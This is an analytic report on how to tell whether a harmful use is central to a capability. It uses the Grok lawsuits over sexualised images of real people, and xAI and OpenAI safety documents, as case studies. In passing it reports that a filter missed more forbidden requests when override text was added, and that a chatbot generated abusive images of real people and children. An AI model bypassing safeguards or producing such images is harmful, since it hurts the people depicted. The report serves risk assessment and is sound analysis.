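# When foreseeable misuse is a core affordance of a capability

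## The question and the terms it needs

In technology risk assessment, "misuse" usually means harm that people do with a product against its maker's wishes, as when a customer wounds somebody with a kitchen knife sold for cooking. Assessors distinguish misuse from malfunction, in which the product itself fails, and attribute it to the user. This works well enough when the harmful use is rare, difficult or largely unrelated to what the product is good at, but it works badly when the harmful use is among the easiest things to do with the product and depends on the same operation that makes the product worth having. The question is how to tell when a harmful use meets both of those last conditions.

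People can describe the same event either way. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok, an AI chatbot that also makes and edits images, over sexualised pictures of real people, including children. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argued that the companies' weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). The developer, SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool. In a fuller version of the statement, the company attributed the pictures to people who were "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, 2026).

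Both descriptions come from parties to a lawsuit, and both could be true. Users with bad intentions did type the requests, and the company may also have built a tool that readily fulfilled them. Thirty-five state attorneys general had already taken roughly that position in a letter to the developer. According to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, they acknowledged that "bad actors" played a part but still blamed the company for making the images easy to produce.

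The remedy depends on whether people attribute the pictures to bad actors or to the tool's design. If bad actors are responsible, the remedy is to close accounts and call the police, and the company does want the individuals prosecuted. If the design is responsible, the company has to change the tool, and should have changed it before launch. The Pennsylvania Attorney General took the second view, calling the users' behaviour "all too predictable". A coalition had asked regulators to investigate the tool's "spicy" feature in August 2025, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI Tool* (2025). The explanation people accept also affects who is penalised, since Virginia wants penalties from the companies, whereas a prosecution falls on the user. A company makes the same choice earlier and less publicly, when it writes its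 own risk assessment. A team that has attributed a harm to the misconduct of a few strangers has little reason to hold back a feature because of it.

### Terms

A capability is something a system can do, whatever anyone uses it for. A kitchen knife can cut, and an image model can change the clothes in a photograph. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, includes in its definition how competently the system does the thing and under what conditions. That addition is worth keeping because a sharp knife works better than a blunt one, both in the kitchen and in a fight. For AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) lists capabilities such as running code, searching the internet and modifying documents. One reason it gives for assessing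 capabilities rather than individual tools is that many different tools allow the same action.

An affordance is a use that a thing makes possible for particular people in a particular setting. A lock pick, for example, has the capability to move the pins inside a lock without the key. It affords a locksmith a way to let a locked-out tenant back in, and it affords a burglar entry to somebody else's flat. It affords most people very little, because they have never learned to use one. Writers on AI safety also use "affordance" to mean a resource or opening available to the AI system itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of an email account, which a system that can write persuasive messages needs before it can send any. Questions about misuse mostly concern what people can do with the system, so they need the first sense.

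A core affordance is a use that the capability supports directly and easily, through the same operation that gives its benefits, such as slicing bread with a kitchen knife. An edge case is a use that needs unusual users, conditions or effort, such as tightening a screw with the knife's tip. Stabbing is harder to classify. A knife cuts flesh the same way it cuts meat, but hardly any kitchen knives are ever used to wound someone on purpose. Whether stabbing counts as a core affordance depends on how much weight one gives to the operation involved, how easy the use is and how common it is.

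The intended purpose is the use that the maker states in instructions, terms, advertising and technical documents. For a car, that is driving within the law. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines "intended use" similarly, except that for products that come without any information, it means the generally understood pattern of use. Otherwise the definition depends on the supplier's own documents, so a supplier who prefers a narrow purpose can write one.

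Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that the maker could reasonably have expected. Speeding is a clear example, since no manual recommends it but every car maker knows that drivers do it. ISO/IEC's test is whether the use can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The European Union's AI Act has its own legal definition. Serbia's standards body notes in its entry on *reasonably foreseeable misuse* that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional, so the term covers both a driver who ignores the speed limit and one who missed the sign.

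A designer therefore cannot disregard a use by calling it misuse. ISO/IEC acknowledge that many suppliers may think customers do not use the product as intended, but still want the design process to consider predictable behaviour. But foreseeable misuse is a wide category. It includes both a toddler chewing the wheel off a toy car and a man picking up a kitchen knife in a quarrel, and it does not specify how closely either act relates to what the product does.

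Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as lock-picking classes and lock picks can. Export-control officials often use the term more narrowly, for goods with both civil and military applications. Bengio and colleagues apply it to research that can help in healthcare or energy but that somebody could also use to develop biological or chemical weapons. The term covers nearly everything useful, and it doesn't specify how the beneficial and harmful uses are connected.

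A hazard is a possible source of harm, however likely that harm is. A knife's edge is a hazard even while the knife lies in a drawer. Risk combines the hazard with the likelihood and severity of the harm. According to ISO/IEC, likelihood depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. When a car is driven too fast, the people on or near the road are exposed, the hazardous event is a skid, and the chance of avoiding harm depends on how much time people have to brake or jump clear. Extra speed makes a skid more likely, leaves less time to react, and worsens the injuries. An empty road reduces exposure but does not change the hazard.

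A safeguard is a measure that blocks or discourages a harmful use. ISO/IEC rank protective measures in a fixed order. Designers should first remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users. For a kitchen knife, the three steps might be a rounded tip, a sheath and a printed warning. Design comes first because guards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. By this ranking, a ban in the terms of service belongs with the printed warning. In the statement Silverman quoted, SpaceX Super Intelligence says that filters screen every prompt and every output. Those filters are guards, and how well they work needs to be tested.

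### Four properties of a harm

Calling a harm "misuse" usually suggests that the maker did not want it, that the maker had no particular reason to expect it, that it seldom happens, and that it comes from the user and not from the way the thing works. These claims are independent, since a harm can be intended, foreseen, frequent or inherent without having the other three properties. A harm is inherent if it comes from the same operation as the benefit.

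When a child swallows the small round battery from a remote control, the harm is merely foreseen. Makers know it can happen, which is why many battery covers have a screw, but nobody intends it and it happens with very few of the remotes in use. The screw helps prevent it without making the remote any worse at changing channels.

Hitting a relative with a hardback dictionary is an example of intention alone. The attacker means to injure, but the publisher had no reason to foresee it, dictionaries are rarely used this way, and the harm comes from the book's weight rather than from the words that make it useful.

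A harm can be frequent without being foreseeable, intended or inherent. Potters gilded the rims of teacups long before kitchens had microwave ovens, and a metal rim can spark in one. Suppose most people who inherit an old tea set discover this by ruining a cup. The potter could not have foreseen the harm, nobody intended it, and it is not inherent, because a plain cup holds tea just as well.

The magnet in a phone holder grips the phone with the same field that can disturb an implanted heart device. That harm is inherent, because a magnet with no field would not hold anything. If the first designer never thought of implants, the harm is also unforeseen. No one intends it, and it is rare because few buyers have an implant and fewer still lean close enough for it to matter.

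Intention needs more care than the dictionary suggests, because it can belong to the user or to the maker. When Bengio and colleagues define "malicious use" as using something to cause harm intentionally, they have the user's intention in mind, and under that heading they place fake intimate images, along with scams and blackmail. They also discuss "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. A person who makes such a picture of a classmate with one of these apps is using it maliciously and is also using it exactly as its maker meant. "Malicious use" is an accurate label there and "misuse" is not, at least if misuse means a departure from the intended purpose. (A maker's intention to cause harm is hard to find without foresight, since someone who designs a thing to do harm normally expects it to.)

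Most real cases combine the properties. Knife wounds are foreseen and inherent, but rare relative to the number of knives. Speeding is foreseen and very frequent, but whether it is inherent is debatable, because a limiter could cap a car's speed and still let its owner get to work. This is a question of separability, meaning how far one can remove a harmful use without losing the beneficial ones.

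In the Grok dispute, the parties are largely talking about different properties. The company's reply concerns users' intentions, Pennsylvania's complaint concerns foresight, and Jones's word "feature" concerns the maker's intention and the design, so none of them refutes another. Inherence should count most in deciding whether a use is core, because an inherent harm remains possible for as long as the thing works the way it does. Frequency changes with price, publicity and access, intentions differ from one user to the next, and what a maker foresees depends partly on how hard the maker looked.

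### Two opposed errors

An assessor who mistakes a central use for an edge case treats every incident as an exception and picks safeguards suited to exceptions, such as a line in the terms of service or a ban after the fact. The capability remains just as easy for the next user to misuse.

The opposite error is to condemn a useful tool for a rare abuse. A town that banned kitchen knives after a stabbing would burden everyone who cooks, and an attacker could use a screwdriver instead. Finding a hazard proves little by itself because, as ISO/IEC observe, all products and systems include hazards and some risk always remains.

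Makers have an obvious motive for the first error, and the public is prone to the second in the week after a shocking case. An assessor can also easily avoid one error by committing the other, either by calling everything misuse or by calling every harm a design flaw. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better data would ease that dilemma but would not necessarily correct an error of classification. For example, a perfect count of speeding drivers would not settle whether speeding is part of what a car is for.

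An assessor has to judge how central a use is to the capability separately from how much risk it carries. An edge case that takes rare skill and great effort can still be high-risk if the harm would be severe enough, and a core affordance may do too little harm to need attention.

### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument can supply criteria for what a thing is for and expose the ones that give absurd results, but it can't establish how many people use an image tool to humiliate a neighbour. Risk documents and regulations show how assessors sort uses before release, but not whether they sort them correctly. Judges and juries in product liability cases work from facts that both sides have contested, but they are deciding who owes damages, which only partly overlaps with the question of what a product does most easily. Statutes on tools for wrongdoing show where legislators were willing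 to draw a line, often based on design and marketing. Dual-use research in biology and chemistry includes cases in which the same finding may help to cure and to kill, and these are a hard test of separability.

How often misuse occurs has to be measured, and studies of what people did with released image tools come closest to doing so. The data are patchy. Bengio and colleagues find that most evidence on harm from fake AI content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement, and that victims of AI-driven fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Case reports on AI agents can show that a use is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is. An absence of reports is even weaker evidence. ISO/IEC warn drafters of standards that a product with few accidents, or none on record, is not necessarily low-risk.

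## What makes a use part of what a thing is for

Philosophers, psychologists and designers have proposed several ways of deciding what a product is for without relying only on what its maker says. Some look at the object and its users, while others look at the instructions people pass on or why people keep making it. These accounts can disagree about whether a harmful use is central or incidental.

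### What an object offers

In *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James J. Gibson invented the noun "affordance" for whatever the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance depends on the animal's body. For example, a flat, rigid surface affords sitting if it is at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult. An affordance can also depend on institutions, since a postbox affords posting a letter only where there is a postal system. It does not depend on what anyone wants at the moment, so the postbox affords posting even to a passer-by with no letter to send.

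If an affordance doesn't change with the user's wishes, it presumably doesn't change with the maker's either. A product can afford a use even if its maker hopes nobody will use it that way. Gibson also pairs benefits with injuries throughout. Fire affords warming and burning, and a knife affords cutting or being cut, depending on how a person handles it.

Gibson's theory of affordances doesn't rank an object's uses, so it can't be used to decide whether throwing is more central to stones than holding down paper. Gibson observes that a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or a pendulum bob to show that people needn't sort objects into fixed classes.

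Donald Norman, in *Affordances and Design*, regrets having brought the word "affordance" into design without the adjective "perceived". Every computer screen affords touching, even if it doesn't respond to touch. Designers mostly care whether a user perceives that an action is possible and worth doing, and words on the screen are one way to show this. An image editor that carries out any typed instruction can undress the person in a photograph whether or not its menu has an entry for doing so. But a menu entry quickly shows the idea to people who would never have thought of it. A maker can therefore promote a use without changing the underlying capability.

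The sociologist Jenny Davis has tried to grade such pushes by strength. In *Theorizing Affordances*, Davis and Chouinard (2016) object to the "false binary" in which an artefact either affords something or does not. They propose that an artefact can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow a use. The verbs are metaphors for how strongly a design steers people. A seat-belt chime requests that the driver buckle up, and an ignition lock that keeps the engine off until the belt is fastened demands it. A car can refuse speeding with a limiter, discourage it with a warning light, allow it by having no such device, or encourage it with a "sport" button. Davis (2015) applied an early version of the scheme to social media, where Twitter encourages short posts and Tumblr longer ones.

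The verbs cover only how a thing affords a use. Davis told Laddapong (2021), in *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, that the other half of the framework covers for whom and under what circumstances. The conditions are roughly whether people notice the use (perception), have the skill for it (dexterity), and have the acceptance of those around them (cultural and institutional legitimacy).

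The scale helps in judging safeguards. A ban in the terms of service at most discourages a use. A filter that works refuses the use, but one that users can get around by rewording their request only discourages it, whatever the company calls the filter.

### Plans, copies and side effects

*Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) starts instead from what people do with objects. It defines a use plan as a series of considered actions, involving one or more objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. A plan for making coffee, for example, includes putting water in the pot and grounds in the filter. On this view, designing is mainly working out such plans and communicating them. A person may justifiably call a capacity the object's function if three conditions hold. The person believes that the object has the capacity and that the plan works partly because of it, can justify both beliefs,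 and has either passed the plan on to others or received it from someone else.

This lets Houkes and Vermaas separate effective use, which follows a plan that it is rational to carry out, from proper use. A use is proper when it follows a plan that society has institutionalised, typically because recognised designers produced it. Prising open a paint tin with a screwdriver is effective but not proper, and so is using one competently to break into a house. A thing can also gain new proper uses. Aspirin's traditional plan is an occasional high dose for pain, and a newer plan is a low daily dose to prevent blood clots.

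The phrase "recognised designers" is the theory's weak point. A company may publish a plan for the harmless use of its product while strangers on a forum publish equally careful steps for a harmful one. The theory leaves open whether the harmful plan has become institutionalised if ten times as many people follow it, and this is the case an assessor would most like settled.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defines function by a thing's history instead. Very roughly, a thing has F as its proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did F partly because of the copied properties, and their doing F led to the present copy. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept their owners alive to reproduce. On this definition, a can opener that can't open any can is still for opening cans, and holding down paper is not a rock's function even if the rock works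 as a paperweight.

Repeat sales are the closest thing a commercial product has to descent. A factory makes kitchen knives this year because last year's sold, and those sold because people could chop onions with them. If customers bought a tool mainly to do harm, and those sales kept it in production, doing harm would be one of its functions, regardless of the use stated on its packaging. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, reasons this way about dynamite. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend it for killing people, but killing people is one of its functions to the extent that this use helps explain why dynamite continues to exist.

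Philosophers disagree about whether a theory built for hearts also fits products. Griffiths, in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, thinks a broader notion of selection can cover human artefacts. By contrast, *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* argues that selection picks out functions incorrectly and that fitness has no cultural counterpart. It concludes that philosophers should study how people reproduce and use things.

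A more practical difficulty with the historical account is that a new product has no ancestors. Millikan allows for this with a second clause, under which a thing can derive its function from whatever produced it, including a conscious purpose, so a first model gets its function from its designer's intention. The account therefore relies on the maker's purpose when a tool has not yet been released, which is when an assessor needs an alternative to that purpose.

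The British management theorist Stafford Beer wanted to disregard declared intentions and held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". If a complaints office has spent twenty years wearing people out and settling nothing, Beer would judge its purpose by that record and not by its mission statement. The obvious objection is that the maxim turns every side effect into a purpose, so that hospitals would exist partly to pass infections between patients. Houkes and Vermaas can avoid this result because designers selected the car for a plan of getting people from one place to another, and that history separates transport from noise and pollution. Millikan's definition also avoids it, since people don't order more cars to get the exhaust.

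Beer's maxim therefore fails as a definition, but it works better as a rule about evidence. If a system does something year after year while the people in charge know about it and could change it, that is good evidence that they are willing to tolerate it.

### Harm that the maker foresees

Makers often rely on the difference between tolerating a harm and intending it. The traditional statement of this difference is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. It permits an act with a bad effect if the act is acceptable in itself, the agent does not aim at the bad effect as an end or as a means, and the good effect is weighty enough to justify the bad one. A dentist and a torturer using the same drill both know that it will hurt. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine that the drilling turns out to be painless, which would please the dentist but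 defeat the torturer's purpose.

The distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects is harder to maintain when the effect is nearly certain. Suppose a man blows up an aeroplane in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo. He would be happy for the passengers to survive, but few people would accept this as a defence to murder. English law does not accept it either. In *Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that a jury may find intention where death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it.

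This reasoning doesn't apply directly to manufacturers. A firm that sells ten million kitchen knives can be practically certain that somebody will wound somebody with one of them, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the firm intends the wound. Unlike the bomber, who is certain about the result of a single act, the firm knows only that some injuries will occur across all its sales, and their number can rise with sales even if each knife becomes safer. The likelihood of harm per customer is a better guide. A shopkeeper who knows that four in five buyers of a gadget will injure someone with it is much more like the bomber.

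So a maker can use the distinction to deny wanting the harm, at least where harmful use is rare. But the doctrine also requires the maker to show that the benefits are weighty enough, which is hard to do if a cheap precaution would have preserved them and prevented the harm. The denial also fails when the business needs its harmful customers. If they supply most of the subscriptions and all of them left, the maker's plan would fail, just as the torturer's would.

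Where the customer pays for a degrading picture and the picture is itself the injury, the maker cannot convincingly say that it wanted only the money, not anyone's humiliation. This claim raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness, which is that almost nobody intends any harm if their aims are described narrowly enough. Heyndels also points out that a designer without bad intentions may still be culpably ignorant, and places a heavy duty to look for harmful consequences on people who create new technologies for many users.

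### Whether tools are neutral

A maker may also argue that only a tool's uses have moral character, not the tool itself. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has given the fullest argument for this view. In *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, Costa and Andrade (2024) call it the best defence of neutrality, but reject it. As Miller reconstructs the argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt holds that an artefact can contain values in an interesting sense only if people can identify them empirically from the artefact, and that they cannot. He concludes that artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in the trivial sense that all human decisions involve values.

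Pitt's main target is a story from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner says that the planner Robert Moses made the overpasses on Long Island's parkways unusually low so that buses could not pass, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on buses away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but the philosophical point does not depend on it. Pitt asks where the racism is in the blueprint. The blueprint gives the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks the height as embodying a value. Pitt's strongest argument is that the same bridges would not have kept anyone out if manufacturers had responded by building lower buses, because what an object does to people depends on everything around it.

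The best reply to Pitt is that some features have only one plausible explanation. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, performing that function effectively requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Miller draws on Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps, whose furnaces had extra chambers for speed and did not keep the ashes of different bodies apart. An investigator can infer the purpose from the construction, which Pitt thought nobody could do.

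Heyndels rejects several of Miller's arguments but reaches the same conclusion for different reasons. Heyndels argues that artefacts are more than physical objects, because people can sensibly call a hammer good or bad at its job, and historians and sociologists regularly find out what things were for. Heyndels also notes that Pitt claims artefacts *cannot* embody values, so one counterexample is enough to refute the claim, while Pitt's critics can accept that many tools are neutral.

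The critics have the stronger argument, but it helps an assessor less than one might hope. Hardly any product meets Miller's third condition, since a maker can nearly always find some other reasonable justification. The bars that stop homeless people from lying down on city benches, one of Miller's own examples, also help old people stand up. Miller takes a more useful contrast from Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes. A sea dike's function, protection from flooding, is hard to distinguish from the value it serves, which is safety, whereas a knife's function is easy to distinguish from the ends people pursue with it.

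The dispute affects what engineers should do. Miller argues that if people will merely use a tool badly, engineers have to weigh the bad uses against the good ones, but if the tool embodies an evil, they should refuse to build it. Very few products embody an evil as the furnaces do. For the rest, someone has to weigh the uses, and needs to know how closely the bad ones are tied to the good ones.

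### Five tests

The accounts above suggest five tests of whether a harmful use is core. The selection and order of the tests are new to this report.

The first test is *same operation*. A harmful use meets it if it differs from the beneficial use only in its target or in whether the people affected have consented. In Gibson's example of fire, burning someone meets the test because the same heat warms and burns. Hitting someone with a dictionary does not meet it.

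*Separability*, the degree to which a maker can remove the harmful use without affecting legitimate ones, comes from the neutrality dispute. When a maker cannot remove the harmful use alone, any restriction also hinders legitimate users, a problem that writers on AI call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. High separability suggests that the harmful use isn't core, but it also makes leaving that use in place much harder to excuse.

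The test of *ease* is whether the harm needs a workaround, such as defeating a filter or modifying the product. Work by Norman and by Davis and Chouinard explains why this matters, as does an essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. The essay grants that guns may not kill people themselves but argues that they make a particular kind of killing much more likely.

*Share of use* is the proportion of actual use that is harmful. It matters because, on Millikan's account, a product is for the uses that keep it in production. American copyright law has a related test for "substantial noninfringing uses". Before release, an assessor can only estimate the share, usually from similar products.

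The last test, *design and promotion*, is whether the maker built features for the harmful use or advertised that use. If Houkes and Vermaas are right that designing is largely communicating plans, an advertisement that shows customers how to cause the harm is part of the design.

### A knife, a lock pick and a clothes-removal app

| Test | Kitchen knife: wounding someone | Lock pick: entering without permission | Clothes-removal app: fake nudes of people who have not agreed |
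|---|---|---|---|
| Same operation | Yes; the target differs | Yes; only consent differs | Yes; only consent differs |
| Separability | Low; a rounded tip prevents some stabbing | Almost none | Low for the app, higher for image editing in general |
| Ease | No workaround | No workaround, but much practice | No workaround |
| Share of use | Tiny | Unknown, probably small | Probably large |
| Design and promotion | No | Depends on the seller | Yes |

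The app is the easy case, though whether its harmful use is separable depends on how we describe the software. Someone could use it on their own photograph or with a partner's agreement, but an uploaded picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. Without the non-consensual pictures, there may not be much of a business left, a guess that audits of clothes-removal sites can check. If we describe the same software as a photo editor, the harmful use looks quite separable, because the maker can block undressing and still let people change the colour of a jacket.

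Both descriptions are accurate. The assessor has to choose a level of description before applying the test, and the sensible choice is the narrowest function that the maker could switch off separately. Otherwise a company can answer any complaint about undressing people in images by pointing to the benefits of photo editing in general.

With the lock pick, the trouble lies in ease. A burglar needs long practice, but so does a locksmith, and once either has learned, the pins move in the same way whoever owns the flat. Compared with the legitimate use, then, the harm takes no extra effort. Compared with what most people can manage, it is difficult. The test concerns the first comparison. The second affects how many people will do the harm, so it belongs in an estimate of likelihood. (That number may be small in any case, since a burglar with a brick gets in sooner. But a picked lock shows little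 damage, and the records could easily miss some.)

Sellers can promote the same tool for different uses. One shop sells a set of lock picks to trainee locksmiths, and another advertises the identical set for getting into a neighbour's flat unheard. The second shop deserves blame that the first does not, although both sets can do the same things.

The tests give the most divided results for the kitchen knife. Operation, separability and ease suggest that wounding is a core use, while share of use and promotion suggest that it isn't. The tests measure different things, so the question shouldn't be settled by counting how many fall on each side. Operation and ease should decide whether a use is core, since they concern what the capability does and how much effort the harm takes. By that standard, wounding is a core affordance of a kitchen knife. Few people want to wound someone, but those who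 do need no unusual skill or equipment.

Classifying wounding as a core affordance of knives doesn't mean cutlers are to blame, because wounding is rare enough that shops can reasonably go on selling knives. It does mean that a stabbing isn't a freak event unrelated to how knives work. A shop that advertised blunt letter openers as burglary tools would plainly be to blame, even though burglary would remain an edge case for letter openers.

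## How risk assessments and regulations sort uses before release

Before a product goes on sale, its maker has to decide which harms to test for, which to prohibit and which to leave out, without data on how customers use it. The maker records these decisions in documents that regulators and courts may later read. AI companies mostly record them in model cards, use policies and safety frameworks. The same harm can get a different label in each, and the label often depends more on the document's purpose than on how the harm comes about.

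### Model cards, use policies and safety frameworks

A model card is a short description of a trained model for people who may want to use it. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to list a model's main intended uses, intended users and "out-of-scope" uses. They compared the out-of-scope entry to the warning labels on food and toys. Their sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs lists detecting emotions as out of scope, because the people who labelled the training pictures recorded only how faces looked and not what the people pictured felt.

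In this original sense, an out-of-scope use is one that the model does badly. Somebody who uses the smile detector to find out who is happy will get wrong answers. Undressing a person in a photograph, however, does the most harm when the model does it well. If a developer puts both uses under one heading, readers can't tell whether a warning means that the model will do the task badly or that it can do the task well enough to cause harm.

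SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still uses the older kind of warning. The company states that the model, which produces only text, is "not intended for" making high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, law and finance without human oversight. For other restrictions, the card refers readers to the company's acceptable-use policy.

An acceptable-use policy is the part of the contract that lists what customers must not do. It gives the company grounds for closing an account. Those grounds don't depend on how easy a banned use is or how many customers attempt it, so a policy seldom contains evidence on either point.

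A system card is usually longer than a model card and covers the whole product, including the filters around the model, with test results. A safety framework sets out in advance which risks the company will test for and what results it would accept. In mid-2025, a company could release a model in the United States without first publishing any of these documents. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the model was released without a system card. xAI, as Grok's developer was then called, issued one in August. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. The report may be part of a model card or system card.

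### Editing real people's likenesses

xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) is the launch announcement for an image generator called Aurora. In it the company advertises photorealism, precise obedience to written instructions, "realistic portraits of humans" and the ability to edit pictures that users supply. The example of editing turns a cat into a cartoon. The announcement has no section on risks.

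Someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague needs all the advertised features. They upload the colleague's photograph and write a one-sentence instruction, and the realism makes the result convincing. The announcement is not evidence of whether training or filters would have stopped the model from following such an instruction. But it is good evidence on the test of same operation, and xAI published it before the feature had reached all users.

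The company had certainly thought of the harm by the following month. In the acceptable-use policy that took effect on January 2, 2025, xAI (2025) told customers that they could use the service "as you see fit" if they obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected its guardrails. The policy lists "Depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" under "Comply with the law", alongside copyright and spam. Bioweapons and the destruction of property come under a separate rule against harming people. By classifying the harm as lawbreaking, xAI made it a matter of the customer's conduct. Like most contracts, the policy cites no tests.

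In the summer of 2025, xAI added a feature called "Spicy Mode". According to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), the feature permits partial adult nudity, while the company still prohibited pornography that uses real people's likenesses. These rules are compatible, since a customer might want a picture of an invented person. But a service that offers nudity and accepts photographs has to distinguish real people from invented ones at every request, which can't be done through its terms alone.

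xAI's test results from that autumn concern other things. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, groups the tests under "abuse potential", "concerning propensities" (lying and flattery) and "dual-use capabilities". To measure abuse potential, the company sent the model several thousand prohibited requests in six languages, and it answered 5% or 7% of them, depending on the version. (Results in earlier cards had covered only the English requests, owing to an error that xAI discovered while preparing this one.) The company also tested a filter that screens requests before they reach the model. The filter missed 3% of forbidden biology questions, and 20% when testers added text designed to override the system's instructions. xAI lists child sexual abuse material among the subjects that its filters reject, but the published filter results cover only biology and chemistry. None of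 the reported tests involves editing a photograph of a person.

xAI could fairly reply that Grok 4.1 is a language model and that the card was never meant to cover pictures. That reply isn't available for the company's safety framework, which applies to its AI models in general. In the version dated December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) divides risk into "malicious use" and "loss of control", meaning harm by bad actors and harm by an AI system that escapes human direction. The company sets two numerical limits for release. A model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. Intimate images and likenesses do not come up. On January 5, 2026, Insurance Journal was reporting that Grok had made sexual images of children.

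The framework's emphasis partly follows the law it was written to satisfy. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. A tool used to humiliate a hundred thousand people in separate incidents would probably not meet that definition. But xAI writes that its two categories include more than catastrophes, so it could have added smaller harms.

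Another problem is that xAI tied refusals to users' intent. The framework's basic policy is to decline requests that show "clear intent" to commit a seriously harmful crime. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* describes an instruction for the chatbot to assume that users mean well, and cites the safety researcher Alex Georges, who thought this made it "incredibly easy" to produce illegal images. A request to put the woman in a photograph into a bikini does not reveal the user's intent, because it could come from the woman herself or from a man who is harassing her. A rule that depends on signs of malice will therefore let most such requests through.

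The main risk categories changed little afterwards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, still measures safety on two axes, malicious use and loss of control, with added tests for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. The use policy changed more. In the version effective August 14, 2026, SpaceXSI (2026), the same company under a newer name, drops the phrase "as you see fit" and explicitly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons," though the ban is still a rule for customers.

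OpenAI labelled the harm differently in its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which accompanied the release of the video and sound generator on September 30, 2025. It kept the word "misuse" in the heading "Misuse of Likeness & Deceptive Content", but attributed the concern to the model's "ability to generate hyperrealistic video and audio", which was also the main reason to use Sora. That comes close to conceding that the misuse is a core affordance, as this report uses the term.

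OpenAI based its launch safeguards on this diagnosis. It restricted uploads of images that showed a photorealistic person and disabled video uploads. Restricting inputs works even when nobody can tell what the user's motive is. OpenAI also blocked videos of real people unless those people had agreed through its "cameo" feature, which lets users control how others use their likeness.

OpenAI also reported how well its filters worked. The company and outside testers collected thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden material. OpenAI ran them through a version of the model that lacked the usual refusals and checked how much of the resulting material the filters caught. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, the filters blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos and let through 97.6% of harmless ones. Together, these figures roughly measure separability. The harmful use would have been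 much harder to remove if catching the unsafe videos had required blocking half of the harmless ones.

The 98.4% figure is less reassuring if people try many times. If every attempt had the same 1.6% chance of getting past the filter, a user would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 43 attempts. But the user would first have to get past the prompt filter and the upload restrictions, which the figure doesn't cover, and might lose the account before succeeding. The figure comes from OpenAI's own prompts and graders, and OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts were in each category.

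OpenAI later relaxed the upload rule. *Creating with Sora safely* announces that users may make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them consent. This may deter careless users, and it lets the company blame the user if the claim is false, but a harasser can tick the box as easily as anyone else. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI 'Doubling Down' on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had decided to discontinue Sora.

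For its still-image generator, OpenAI again started with what the model had become able to do. Under "New Safety Challenges", the system card *ChatGPT Images 2.0* explains that "heightened realism" could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual ones of real people. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the next version, advertises edits that keep more of the original picture's details. Keeping faces unchanged helps a customer replace the background of a family portrait, but it also helps someone make a fake nude.

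OpenAI's documents are the better risk assessments because the company named a capability, then restricted and tested it. That doesn't mean fewer people were harmed through OpenAI's products.

### The European definitions

The EU's AI Act gives legal force to the distinction that companies draw for themselves. Its definition of a system's "intended purpose", in Article 3(12), begins with the use "intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, so customers' purposes don't count, even when many customers share them.

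The definition also includes "the specific context and conditions of use", which suits a narrow product. If a hospital program were intended for reading chest X-rays of adults, with a radiologist checking the result, using it on a child would fall outside its intended purpose.

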